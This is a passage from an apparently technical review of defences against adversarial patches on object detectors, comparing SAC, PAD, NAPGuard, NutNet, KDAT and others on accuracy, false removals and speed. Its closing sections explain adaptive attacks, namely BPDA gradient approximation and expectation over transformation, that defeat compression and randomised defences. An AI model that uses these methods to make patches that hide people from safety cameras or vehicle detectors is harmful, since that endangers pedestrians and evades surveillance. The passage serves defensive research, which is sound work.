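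Extra masking does even less harm when the attacker wants the detector to report a person who isn't there, because there is no real object to cover. In a test of this attack, a patch made YOLOv2 report people with an AP50 of 35.4, where lower is better for the defender. PAD and NutNet both reduced this to zero, despite their rough masks.

A defence can also succeed when it misses most of the patch. Jing and colleagues counted a patch as located if the mask covered at least half of it. By this measure, Jedi located only 9.4 per cent of the patches that DPatch, an early attack, had placed in the corner of each image. Yet it raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 52.5 to 94.2, close to the 96.1 on clean images. Covering a small part of a patch may have been enough to disrupt its pattern. Jedi may also have weakened patches without locating them. Jing and colleagues attribute its success in a separate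 test, on photographs of printed patches, to the resizing in its autoencoder. If so, Jedi was unintentionally acting as an input transformation.

Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate larger patches more accurately but protect less well against them. A larger patch is easier to see, but it also hides more of the person, and masking the patch doesn't restore the hidden part.

They recommend judging a defence by the average precision of the attacked object, which they found agrees well with the defence's success in stopping attacks. This is to be expected, since both figures measure the detector's output after the defence has run. Average precision is still the right measure for anyone who wants to protect a detector, but overlap remains useful for other purposes, such as collecting evidence of an attack.

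A developer can also train the mask for protection from the start. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) places a U-Net in front of a trained detector with frozen weights. The U-Net outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the system multiplies the image by these numbers. Training adjusts the U-Net only to lower the detector's loss on attacked images and never compares the mask with the patch's true position, so an error in the mask matters only if it affects the boxes. On MS-COCO, this raised YOLOv3's mAP under the strongest attack tested from 26.1 to 46.8, compared with 52.3 for the undefended detector on clean images. The U-Net also learned to cover patches almost completely, which shows that training for protection can produce accurate location, even though accurate location doesn't guarantee protection.

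## Why patch detectors miss patches unlike those they were built on

A patch defence with a good average score may still fail against particular patches, and an attacker needs only one that works. The APDE benchmark of Zheng and colleagues measures both the average and the worst case for 11 defences, nine without a proof of robustness and two certified. Eight of its 13 attacks produced one patch for each of 11 object detectors, and the other five supplied six more patches. Zheng and colleagues applied each of the 94 patches to 1,000 photographs, which produced 94,000 images. The attacks are less varied than these numbers suggest, because three of the eight main attacks are versions of T-SEA and two are versions of AdvTexture.

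The table gives AP50 for people under attacks that hide them. Without a defence, the average was 30.7. Each patch was computed with full knowledge of the object detector but without regard to any defence, so the scores with a defence are upper bounds. Adaptive attacks in the same study lowered many of them.

| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
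| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The lowest scores of the three best defences differ by up to 15 points. Unfamiliar patches don't account for all of this spread, because eight of the nine defences had their lowest score on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector that averaged only 4.6 without a defence. The lowest scores also exclude some of the hardest patches, such as AdvCloak, a patch for clothing that Zheng and colleagues computed for only two of the detectors. SAC scored 4.2 against AdvCloak.

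### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Most defences did little against naturalistic patches. APDE has two kinds of these patches, both showing dogs. GNAP comes from a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, and DM-NAP from a diffusion model. The table shows how many AP50 points each defence added or removed.

| Attack | AP50, no defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | DIFFender | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
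|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +19.73 | +11.01 | +42.64 | +31.46 | +36.98 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +23.45 | +17.70 | +40.47 | +38.43 | +34.47 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | +19.91 | +15.57 | +23.79 | +35.75 | +28.37 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +2.00 | −5.97 | +7.78 | +7.02 | +9.67 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +0.93 | +0.85 | +2.78 | +10.09 | +13.36 |

SAC didn't find the naturalistic patches. Its masks overlapped GNAP patches by less than 0.1 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for T-SEA patches. DIFFender failed differently, as its masks overlapped GNAP patches slightly more than T-SEA patches, at 14 and 8 per cent. It may have lowered AP50 by altering parts of the people as well as the patches.

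With no defence, GNAP leaves AP50 at 73.5, twice as high as T-SEA does. In this benchmark, the patches that best evade the defences are therefore also weak attacks, so a defence has less lost accuracy to recover. If we take the average clean score of 92.7 as the ceiling, NAPGuard recovered about three quarters of the loss from T-SEA, two fifths of the loss from GNAP and an eighth of the loss from DM-NAP. PAD, which is not trained on patches, recovered about two thirds, a half and three fifths respectively. On this measure, PAD handles naturalistic patches nearly as well as others, while NAPGuard and SAC still do much worse on them.

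These shares are rough because the table and the overall average of 30.7 probably cover different patches or detectors. The table's five undefended scores are too high to produce that average, even if AP50 had been zero under the other three main attacks.

Naturalistic patches can also be effective. The supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024) reports that one GNAP dog patch reduced YOLOv5's AP50 to 35.1, lower than the 49.7 under AdvPatch. Lin and colleagues printed naturalistic patches at 50 centimetres instead of 40 because they were less effective at the same size. Yet in their digital tests, one such patch cut YOLOv2's AP50 from 84.7 to 63.7 in one test condition and 47.6 in another. Adding the SAC defence lowered these scores further, to 57.5 and 37.4.

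### Fine detail or unfamiliar images?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, explain the failures by high-frequency content, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

1. Earlier studies found that the harmful part of an adversarial image lies mainly in its high-frequency content, and the same is probably true of patches.
2. The high-frequency content of a naturalistic patch resembles its surroundings more closely than that of an ordinary patch does.
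3. A network that learns to find patches is therefore more likely to learn the wrong pattern from naturalistic ones, and to miss them.

They support the second step with a plot of the frequencies in clean images, images with AdvPatch and images with GNAP. In the high-frequency range, the GNAP images are closer to the clean ones than the AdvPatch images are. The plot covers only one attack of each kind. Their dataset, GAP, also pads images that contain ordinary patches to a fixed size but resizes images that contain naturalistic patches, and resizing alone can change fine detail.

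Their training experiment is better evidence. They sharpened each training image x by computing x − ∇²x, where ∇²x is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel. If a pixel is 120 and its neighbours are all 100, then ∇²x is 400 − 480 = −80 and the pixel becomes 200. Areas of uniform brightness don't change. They trained a patch detector on the original and sharpened versions of each image, with a penalty for differences between the features it computed for the two. Its average precision in locating naturalistic patches rose from 52.9 to 90.9.

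The same training also improved detection of where unfamiliar ordinary patches were, from 59.9 to 91.2 for AdvCloak. The sharpened images may have helped simply by adding variety to the training data, regardless of what makes naturalistic patches hard to find.

Zheng and colleagues reject the high-frequency explanation. Their own histograms show little difference in high-frequency content between naturalistic and ordinary patches. They argue instead that defences miss patches that lie far from the data they learned from. To measure distance they use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a trained network computes for them:

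FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, say there is a single feature, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in one set and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the other. The FID is then 2² + (1 + 4 − 4) = 5.

For patches computed on Faster R-CNN, Zheng and colleagues report distances of 57 to 75 between the three ordinary attacks, T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA. The distances from these to the two naturalistic attacks are 149 to 173. Naturalistic patches would thus be very different from the training data of a defence that learned from ordinary ones. On YOLOv2, however, TC-EGA is at least 142 from every other attack, including the other ordinary ones. NAPGuard's lowest score on that detector, 47.5, was against TC-EGA, so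 a patch can apparently escape detection by being unlike the others, even if it doesn't look natural.

This evidence shows a correlation across a few attacks, and some of it conflicts with the distance explanation. On YOLOv2, GNAP is at a distance of 90 from T-SEA, while TC-EGA is at 163, so naturalistic patches are not always the distant ones. Distance also doesn't explain why NutNet and DIFFender gained so little on naturalistic patches. Both defences look for departures from ordinary images, and on Faster R-CNN the naturalistic patches are further from clean images (156 to 159) than the ordinary patches are (91 to 127), so these defences should find them more easily.

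The distances also do not measure how far each patch is from those a given defence trained on. NAPGuard's training set contained five T-SEA patches and two GNAP patches, according to the supplement to *NAPGuard*. Its gain of 42.64 points against T-SEA and its poor result on GNAP were therefore both on families it had trained on. Both GNAP patches in its training set depicted dogs, as does the GNAP patch in APDE. NAPGuard located its two training patches with an average precision of 95 and 99 in its own tests, but its masks overlapped APDE's GNAP patches by only 11 per cent. Changes within a family may matter as much as a new family, or the difference may come from how the two datasets prepared their images.

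The two explanations overlap, since fine detail is one of the ways images can differ. Zheng and colleagues' histograms show how much fine detail an image has but not how it is arranged, so they don't refute Wu and colleagues' training result. Neither study did the experiment needed to establish a cause, which is to change only a patch's fine detail, or everything except its fine detail, and see whether the defence then finds the patch.

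### What more varied training patches can do

Retraining comes closer to such an experiment, because it changes the defence's training data while keeping the test patches the same. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on APDE's training images, holding out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt as unseen attacks. The table gives AP50 before and after retraining.

| Attack | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
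| T-SEA | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| AdvPatch | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| TC-EGA | 58.2 → 71.4 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 68.5 → 85.3 |
| GNAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt (unseen) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Every score rose, by 15.09 points on average, or 12.5 without SAC's large gain on AdvCloak. NAPGuard now scores between 85 and 86 on all five attacks that were in its training data, so its weakness against naturalistic patches and TC-EGA has gone. This supports the view that unfamiliarity was a large part of the problem, but APDE also supplied about ten times as many training images as GAP, which could also explain some of the improvement.

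SAC's jump from 4.2 to 71.3 makes the results on unseen attacks look more conclusive than they are. Neither AdvCloak nor AdvTshirt is naturalistic, so the test doesn't show whether a defence trained on pictures of dogs would find a patch that resembles something else. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, NAPGuard, whose only naturalistic training examples were two dogs, located flowers and cartoon figures with an average precision above 80, but a penguin with only 68.

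Ad-YOLO's result on AdvCloak shows that varied training data is not enough. Ad-YOLO was trained on the same new patches as SAC but gained only 4 points. One possible reason is that it must recognise all the ordinary object classes as well as patches. When Wu and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO and a network with only a patch class on the same patches, Ad-YOLO's average precision in locating naturalistic patches was 30.8, compared with 52.9 for the other network.

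The choice of data matters as well as the amount. SAC reached 63.2 on AdvCloak after retraining on GAP, so most of its gain did not depend on APDE's larger size. Retraining NAPGuard on Apricot, which has 60 kinds of patch but only 1,011 images, lowered its score from 52.2 to 43.9 on AdvCloak and from 50.2 to 41.3 on AdvTshirt.

NutNet learns what clean images look like, so it needs no adversarial patches for training. It scored 64.1 on AdvCloak, far above the original SAC but 7 to 9 points below the retrained SAC and NAPGuard. More patch data therefore improves some defences, but it is uncertain how much it helps against new kinds of patch.

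Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how familiarity with a patch affects a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains one. They used ten patches computed on image classifiers. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each image into features, and a simple classifier labelled it clean or patched. They trained this classifier on one patch at a time and tested it on that patch or the other nine. The best system for familiar patches was right about 99 per cent of the time. The best system for unseen patches was right for 80 per cent of images from MS-COCO and 77 per cent from ImageNet. Natural noise such as graininess lowered that accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

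The system that did best on familiar patches did not do best on new ones, so a developer who chooses a system by its performance on known patches may choose badly. However, training on a single patch is a severe test, and the study attacked object detectors but tested no defence on them. YOLOv8's mAP fell from 36.7 to 33.4 with a patch and to 15.9 with a patch and noise. The noise may have caused most of the second drop, but Kumar and Agarwal give no score for noise alone.

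### Size and shape

Lin and colleagues measured how much of the harm from a large patch remains after masking. They tested AdvPatch at several sizes on YOLOv2, which scored 84.7 on clean images, and compared each patch with a plain grey square of the same size. Size is the patch's height divided by the diagonal of the person's box.

| Size | AdvPatch, no defence | AdvPatch with NutNet | Grey square |
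|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.25 | 13.6 | 72.1 | 75.1 |
| 0.30 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.35 | 3.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| 0.40 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

At every size, NutNet came within 4 points of the grey square, so most of the remaining loss came from covering the person.

The effect of shape is harder to separate from other differences between patches. Zheng and colleagues compared square, rectangular, circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped patches, and concluded that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it uses rectangular boxes. But NAPGuard scored only slightly lower on the dog shape (74.1) than on the square (78.5), and much lower on the rectangle (52.2). All nine defences did worst on the rectangle, including PAD and NutNet, which did not learn from any patches. Each shape came from a different attack, so AdvCloak, the attack that produced the rectangle,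 may simply be stronger than the others.

Smaller changes to a familiar patch can also defeat a defence. When Lin and colleagues rotated, shrank and otherwise altered AdvPatch, SAC's masks covered 53 per cent of the patch area and Jedi's 39 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for NutNet. The researchers suspect that SAC's training had tuned it to detect large rectangular patches.

### Printed patches and clothing

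To test defences physically, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches in 540 frames, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from angles up to 90 degrees on either side. Defences that worked well in digital tests generally worked well on the prints too, with PAD as the main exception. AP50 rose from about 60 to 85 as distance increased and the attack weakened. It was lowest when the patch roughly faced the camera, and stronger light helped the defences. Eighteen frames per patch are too few to show how these conditions combine.

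In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised a texture for a shirt and trousers on a computer-rendered person against an undefended Faster R-CNN. They then tested it on the same detector with various defences. In the rendered images, AP50 was 0.03 without a defence, 0.43 with SAC, below 0.1 with NAPGuard and 5.3 with Jedi. A detector trained on faint whole-image perturbations scored 62.7.

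Zhang and colleagues then had the clothes made and filmed two people turning round in them. They counted a frame as a successful attack if the detector found no person with a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5. The attack succeeded in 96.09 per cent of frames without a defence, and in the same share with SAC and with NAPGuard. The success rates with these two defences also matched those of the undefended detector on three other sets of clothes, which suggests that they masked nothing that affected detection. The success rate was 92 per cent with APE, which looks for unusual feature values, 79 per cent with Jedi and 28 per cent with LGS. With the adversarially trained detector it was 5.5 per cent.

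SAC did react to some clothing. In the rendered images, the undefended detector had an AP50 of 88.5 on people wearing a random, non-adversarial texture, but adding SAC reduced this to 48.5, presumably because SAC masked the people. Even a perfect mask would help little against such clothes, since it would cover most of the person the detector has to find.

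## What transformations and patch removal cost on clean images and in time

A defence placed in front of a detector processes every image, and nearly all of them are clean. An input transformation removes a little detail from each one, so the detector may miss objects that were already small or faint. Patch removal leaves most clean images unchanged, but when it mistakes an object for a patch, it erases the whole object. SAC made this kind of error when it masked people in a harmless texture.

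Blurring and false patch removals can lower a detector's accuracy score equally, even when one is more dangerous. In a test set of 1,000 people, a blur might hide ten distant people whom the detector could barely find before, while false removals might hide ten people directly in front of the camera. Recall falls by one percentage point in both cases, but the false removals are far more dangerous to people near a moving car.

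### Clean scores for people

Li and colleagues measured clean AP50 for people when they compared PBCAT with other defences, using the Inria photographs and a synthetic dataset that places a computer-rendered person in 130 test scenes. PatchZero finds suspected patch pixels and blanks them out.

| Defence | Inria | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 86.4 |
| UDF | 69.1 | 84.9 |
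| SAC | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 79.4 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 81.1 |
| APE | 96.2 | 81.9 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 90.2 |

All the defences except Ad-YOLO protected the same standard Faster R-CNN. Ad-YOLO's patch class is part of the detector, so Li and colleagues had to rebuild it on Faster R-CNN with its own weights. Ad-YOLO's loss on Inria and gain on the synthetic images may therefore come from differences in training.

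PatchZero and NAPGuard lose almost nothing on Inria but 7.0 and 5.3 points on the synthetic images. This may be because a rendered figure doesn't quite match the photograph behind it and so looks like a patch. UDF does the reverse, losing 27.1 points on Inria and 1.5 on the synthetic images, so a small loss on one dataset doesn't rule out a large one on another. Differences of a point or two mean little, however, with only 130 scenes.

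Neither this comparison nor the APDE benchmark includes JPEG, so neither shows how much compression at a given quality lowers performance on clean images. Among the transformations they include, LGS lowered performance on clean Inria images by only 0.3 points.

### Other detectors and other objects

Defences tend to reduce accuracy on clean images less with Faster R-CNN than with other detectors. In the supplement to their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues measured this loss for nine defences on 11 detectors, using 1,000 photographs from Inria and MS-COCO. Without a defence, AP50 for people was 92.7 on average and 96.9 with Faster R-CNN. The table shows how many points AP50 fell with each defence.

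| Defence | Average loss | Loss on Faster R-CNN | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NAPGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 (Deformable DETR) |
| PAD | 1.3 | 0.1 | 5.0 (YOLOv7) |
| Zmask | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 (YOLOv2) |
| NutNet | 3.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 (YOLOv7) |
| Jedi | 4.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 (Deformable DETR) |
| LGS | 6.1 | 4.1 | 9.9 (CenterNet) |
| DIFFender | 6.2 | 2.1 | 15.9 (Deformable DETR) |

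Every defence that lost more than 1 point on average lost less than its own average on Faster R-CNN. DIFFender lost more than seven times as much on Deformable DETR as on Faster R-CNN.

The Ad-YOLO and LGS rows describe modified versions of those methods. Zheng and colleagues converted both into patch maskers so that all nine defences would fill suspect areas in the same way. Ad-YOLO supplied only the mask, and the original detector found the people, which explains why the loss of 6.2 points in the Inria comparison disappeared. LGS normally dims busy areas, but here it painted over them. It lost 4.1 points on Faster R-CNN, compared with 0.3 when Li and colleagues tested the version that dims. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap suggests that erasing a hedge or a patterned coat does more harm than smoothing it.

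Tests on people alone can also hide a large loss. Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, compared several defences on three kinds of clean image, all with Faster R-CNN:

| Clean images | No defence | LGS | SAC | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Inria) | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 80 classes (MS-COCO) | 48.3 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| Retail products (Superstore) | 96.9 | 79.5 | 96.9 | 64.9 |

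On clean images, PAD lowered detection scores by 0.1 points on people (Inria), 6.3 on everyday objects and 32.0 on retail products. On two other sets of MS-COCO images, scores fell by 11.0 and 7.3 points. Jing and colleagues, who developed PAD, had reported changes of less than half a point on three detectors. The Inria result is consistent with their report, but the larger losses show that their finding doesn't extend to every use. Product packaging may be an especially bad case, since a bold printed design that differs from its surroundings resembles the patches PAD is designed to remove.

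SAC did not lower the score on clean images in any of these three tests. On the retail images, it also left the score under attack unchanged at 56.8, so it apparently removed nothing that mattered. A defence that never acts would also leave the clean score unchanged, so that score is meaningless on its own.

### Real objects erased by mistake

PAD is also the clearest example of patch removal erasing the objects it should protect. In printed-patch tests by Zheng and colleagues, the detector missed people whom PAD had masked.

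PAD's method suggests how this happens. Compression quality is little help in finding a printed patch, so PAD has to look for content that differs from its surroundings, and a person in a patterned jacket against a plain wall also fits that description. If PAD flags more than half of the jacket as suspicious, it paints the whole jacket black.

In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped to develop PAD, measured how often such errors occur. They counted an image as containing a false removal if the number of wrongly masked pixels was more than a tenth of the number correctly masked. The ranges below cover three patches on Inria photographs, and the last column gives Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images, which was 97.1 without a defence.

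| Defence | Images with a false removal | Masked pixels outside the patch | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3–6% | 3–7% | 97.1 |
| Jedi | 2–15% | 59–80% | 96.6 |
| PAD | 88–93% | 57–62% | 97.0 |
| NutNet | 95–100% | 64–90% | 97.0 |

PAD masked 1,300 to 1,600 pixels outside the patch for every 1,000 it masked inside. Jing and colleagues show examples where it masked faces and shop windows. This damage has little effect on clean mAP, because the test measures only the detection of people, and a detector can often find a person whose face is missing. The damage does matter if the image is used for something else, such as identifying the person.

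These rates come from attacked images, so they don't mean that PAD damages nine out of ten clean images. A defence may mask too much around a real patch and still leave a clean image unchanged.

Jing and colleagues attribute most false removals to a lack of semantic understanding, and propose a defence called SATED that uses a multimodal language model. The model describes areas that seem out of place, then checks each one against its surroundings before accepting it as a patch. A segmentation model outlines the area and an image generator repaints it. SATED made false removals in only 1 to 5 per cent of the same images. Without the check against the surroundings, the rate rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent for one patch and from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent for another, but did not change for a third. SATED is probably too slow for live video because it runs three large models on every image.

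Another approach is to search less of the image. APEX (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*) examines only the areas around possible objects, including those the detector gives a confidence as low as 0.1. This should prevent false removals in background far from these areas. But the remaining false removals would be on or near possible objects, so they could be the harmful ones that hide real objects.

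### One false removal in a thousand frames

Even a small error rate produces many errors on video. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a defence that makes one false removal per 1,000 clean frames would make 108 an hour.

Now suppose that someone with an adversarial patch appears once in 1,000 hours and stays in view for ten seconds, or 300 frames. If the defence removes the patch in 90 per cent of those frames, the totals for the 1,000 hours are:

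- 270 frames in which it correctly removes a patch;
- about 108,000 frames in which it removes something else.

Only one removal in 401 is then correct. A system that called a guard at each removal would soon have guards who ignored it.

Most false removals may be harmless, because they cover a wall or a tree. But if only 1 per cent of them hide a pedestrian, a pedestrian would be missing from 1,080 frames, four times the 270 frames in which the defence helped. To break even by this count, the defence could make at most one false removal per 4,000 frames.

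Counting frames ignores how much each frame matters and whether errors cluster. An attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, so a frame under attack may matter more than an ordinary one. Errors on video also tend to come in runs, since a jacket that looks like a patch in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The 108 errors in an hour might be three or four episodes of about a second each. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can bridge a single missing frame much more easily than a whole second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

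Tests on a thousand photographs are too small to detect such rates. If a defence erased nothing in 1,000 independent clean images, its true error rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level. On video at 30 frames per second, that would be 324 false removals an hour. SAC could therefore have an error rate that would be unacceptable in a car, even though its scores in the APDE supplement were unchanged.

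### Time per image

Zheng and colleagues also timed the nine defences. The right-hand column adds the distance a car travels at 50 km/h before the result is ready.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.044 | 0.6 m |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.062 | 0.9 m |
| NutNet | 0.071 | 1.0 m |
| Zmask | 0.42 | 6 m |
| NAPGuard | 0.46 | 6 m |
| LGS | 0.83 | 12 m |
| Jedi | 3.4 | 47 m |
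| DIFFender | 12 | 170 m |
| PAD | about 30 | about 420 m |

SAC is fast because its U-Net is small and its shape-completion step takes time proportional to the number of pixels. PAD and DIFFender run much larger models.

At 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, so even SAC would fall behind if it processed images one at a time. More processors could fix this by working on several frames at once, but they would not shorten the delay before each result. PAD would need about 900 copies to keep up with a single camera, and each result would still arrive half a minute late, which rules it out for driving and live alarms.

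Surveillance is often less demanding. *Fight Fire with Fire*, which defends a detector by inserting its own patches into the image, runs at about ten frames a second, and its developers consider that acceptable for spotting patch attacks. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet are at least that fast in the table. A gate camera that checks one frame a second could also use Zmask, NAPGuard or LGS. PAD might still serve for examining recordings, although it would take 30 hours to process an hour of video sampled at one frame a second.

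Processing times depend heavily on the software and hardware. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues found that adding SAC to Faster R-CNN increased the time from 43 to 58 milliseconds, while PAD took 43 seconds per image. LGS took just over 0.6 seconds in their test, but *Fight Fire with Fire* reports roughly 0.1 seconds or less. A better implementation might therefore make LGS fast enough for video. PAD would have to run several hundred times as fast to process ten frames a second.

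Some defences also take time to prepare. Liu and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card plus eight hours on ten to train SAC's U-Net for MS-COCO. Their adversarially trained detector took 32 hours on ten cards for each of ten passes through the data. Developers do this training once, whereas a slow defence delays every image.

### KDAT: moving the defence into training

KDAT tries to avoid both costs by changing the detector's weights, so that nothing has to alter the image or search for a patch. It is a form of adversarial training that uses knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues start from a finished detector and proceed as follows:

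1. **Copy the detector.** One copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed. The other becomes the student.
2. **Prepare attacks.** Each clean training image gets several attacked versions, with patches of different shapes and sizes.
3. **Compare.** The teacher processes the clean image. The student processes the clean image and a random selection of its attacked versions.
4. **Update the student.** Training penalises wrong boxes and labels, and also differences between the student's and the teacher's internal features, class probabilities and a further output that depends on the type of detector. For Faster R-CNN this is the objectness score.

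The loss is a weighted sum of these four parts. Each part has the form

B × (error on the clean image) + A × (average error on the attacked versions),

where A and B control the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. If B = 1, A = 0.5, the clean error is 0.2 and the errors on two attacked versions are 0.6 and 1.0, the part contributes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

A patch hides part of the image, so the student cannot match the teacher's features there. For attacked images, the teacher therefore receives a copy with a black shape in place of the patch, and the student learns to ignore the patch instead of predicting what it covers. If the student does better than the teacher on a clean image, the student's own output on that image becomes the target instead of the teacher's.

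Only the student runs after training. It has the same structure as the original detector, so the time per image stays at 43 milliseconds for Faster R-CNN and 34 for DETR.

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues trained KDAT on 200 MS-COCO images with DPatch attacks, then tested it on DPatch and two other patch attacks. The figures are mAP on clean and attacked images:

| Detector | Attack | Clean: before → after | Attacked: before → after |
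|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 48.3 → 50.6 | 22.9 → 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Google patch (unseen) | 51.9 → 50.1 | 16.4 → 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Masked PGD (unseen) | 49.6 → 52.0 | 22.3 → 34.3 |
| DETR | DPatch | 58.9 → 61.3 | 35.2 → 50.1 |
| DETR | Google patch (unseen) | 54.8 → 57.9 | 31.0 → 43.5 |
| DETR | Masked PGD (unseen) | 53.4 → 55.9 | 32.7 → 43.5 |

Clean accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in five of the six rows. This resembles the earlier results in which attacked images acted as extra training data. On the retail products, clean accuracy fell from 96.9 to 95.6, while the score under attack rose from 56.8 to 78.8. That test had only 30 attacked images, and KDAT had to train on masked images because the dataset has no clean versions of the attacked ones.

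KDAT also resisted unfamiliar patches on people. After training on three naturalistic patches, it scored 86 to 92 against three others, while the undefended detector scored 40 to 65. PAD did better than KDAT against two of the four printable patches, scoring 77.0 to KDAT's 66.5 on one and 75.6 to 68.5 on the other.

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues probably overstate the gains under attack on MS-COCO, because they kept only attacked test images that had misled the undefended detector. Almost any other detector would do better than the undefended one on these images, even if it were just as easy to attack. The comparison with other defences is fairer, since they all benefit from the same selection.

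They also attacked KDAT directly, by optimising a 75 by 75 patch for each of 100 images until it misled the detector. Successful attacks on Faster R-CNN took an average of 351 steps after KDAT training, up from 325 before. For DETR, the average rose from 384 to 426. An attacker who has the new weights therefore needs only about a tenth more computation, so most of KDAT's measured protection is against patches made for a different detector.

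## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

Researchers usually test patch removal with patches computed against the detector alone, which can greatly overstate how well a defence works. Suppose a defence catches 990 of 1,000 patches that hide a person from the detector. Its success rate is 99 per cent, but an attacker with a copy of the defence can try all 1,000 in advance and print one of the ten it misses.

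An attacker can also target the defence itself. SAC's U-Net is a neural network like the detector, so an attacker can search for a pattern that both hides the person and keeps the U-Net's output low. Meeting both aims is harder than meeting one, so the defence may still help, but measuring how much requires attacking the detector and the defence together.

When such an attack fails, either the system is robust because no permitted change can fool it, or harmful changes exist and the search did not find them.

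### When compression hides the gradient

A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients but doesn't remove the harmful changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, identifies three causes: steps with no usable gradient, random choices, and very long chains of computation in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

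JPEG compression is an example of a step with no usable slope. The system computes f(T(x)), where T is the compression and f the detector. To find out how a pixel affects the loss, the attacker multiplies the slope of the loss at the compressed image by the slope of T. But T rounds values, which removes small changes. With a rounding step of 50, values of 13 and 14 both become 0. The slope of T is therefore zero, which makes the product zero, and a search that follows gradients never leaves its starting point. A larger change can still alter the compressed image and may harm detection, since a value of 26 rounds to 50.

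Athalye and colleagues' answer is to approximate. A transformation has to leave clean images almost unchanged, or the detector would stop working, so T(x) is close to x. The attacker can therefore treat T as if its slope were 1:

∇ₓ L(f(T(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)) at z = T(x).

The real compression still runs whenever the attacker evaluates an image, so only the damage that survives compression counts in the search. Each step of the search is slightly wrong, but it still makes progress over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In their tests, it worked far less well, or not at all, when they also used the approximation to evaluate the image.

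They used it on four of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested on image classifiers, including JPEG compression. To defeat the fifth, random cropping and rescaling, they averaged over the random choices, as explained below. The best of the five had kept accuracy above 60 per cent when the attacker ignored the defence. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to zero and every attacked image received the label that the attacker had chosen. The transformations had made harmful changes to an image hard to find, but such changes still existed. These attacks used faint perturbations against classifiers, but compression blocks the gradient whatever network follows it. JPEG and smoothing also lost most of their benefit for object detectors when Liu and colleagues optimised patches to account for the transformation.

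### Averaging over random choices

A defence can also mask gradients by making random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker doesn't know which choice the system will make next, and a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for another.

The standard attack on defences that transform the input at random is expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the attacker samples several of the random choices, estimates the average slope of the loss and follows it. If the slopes for one pixel under four choices are +0.9, −0.7, +0.5 and −0.3, an attacker who looks at only one choice has an even chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. The average is +0.1, so raising the pixel's value increases the loss on average.

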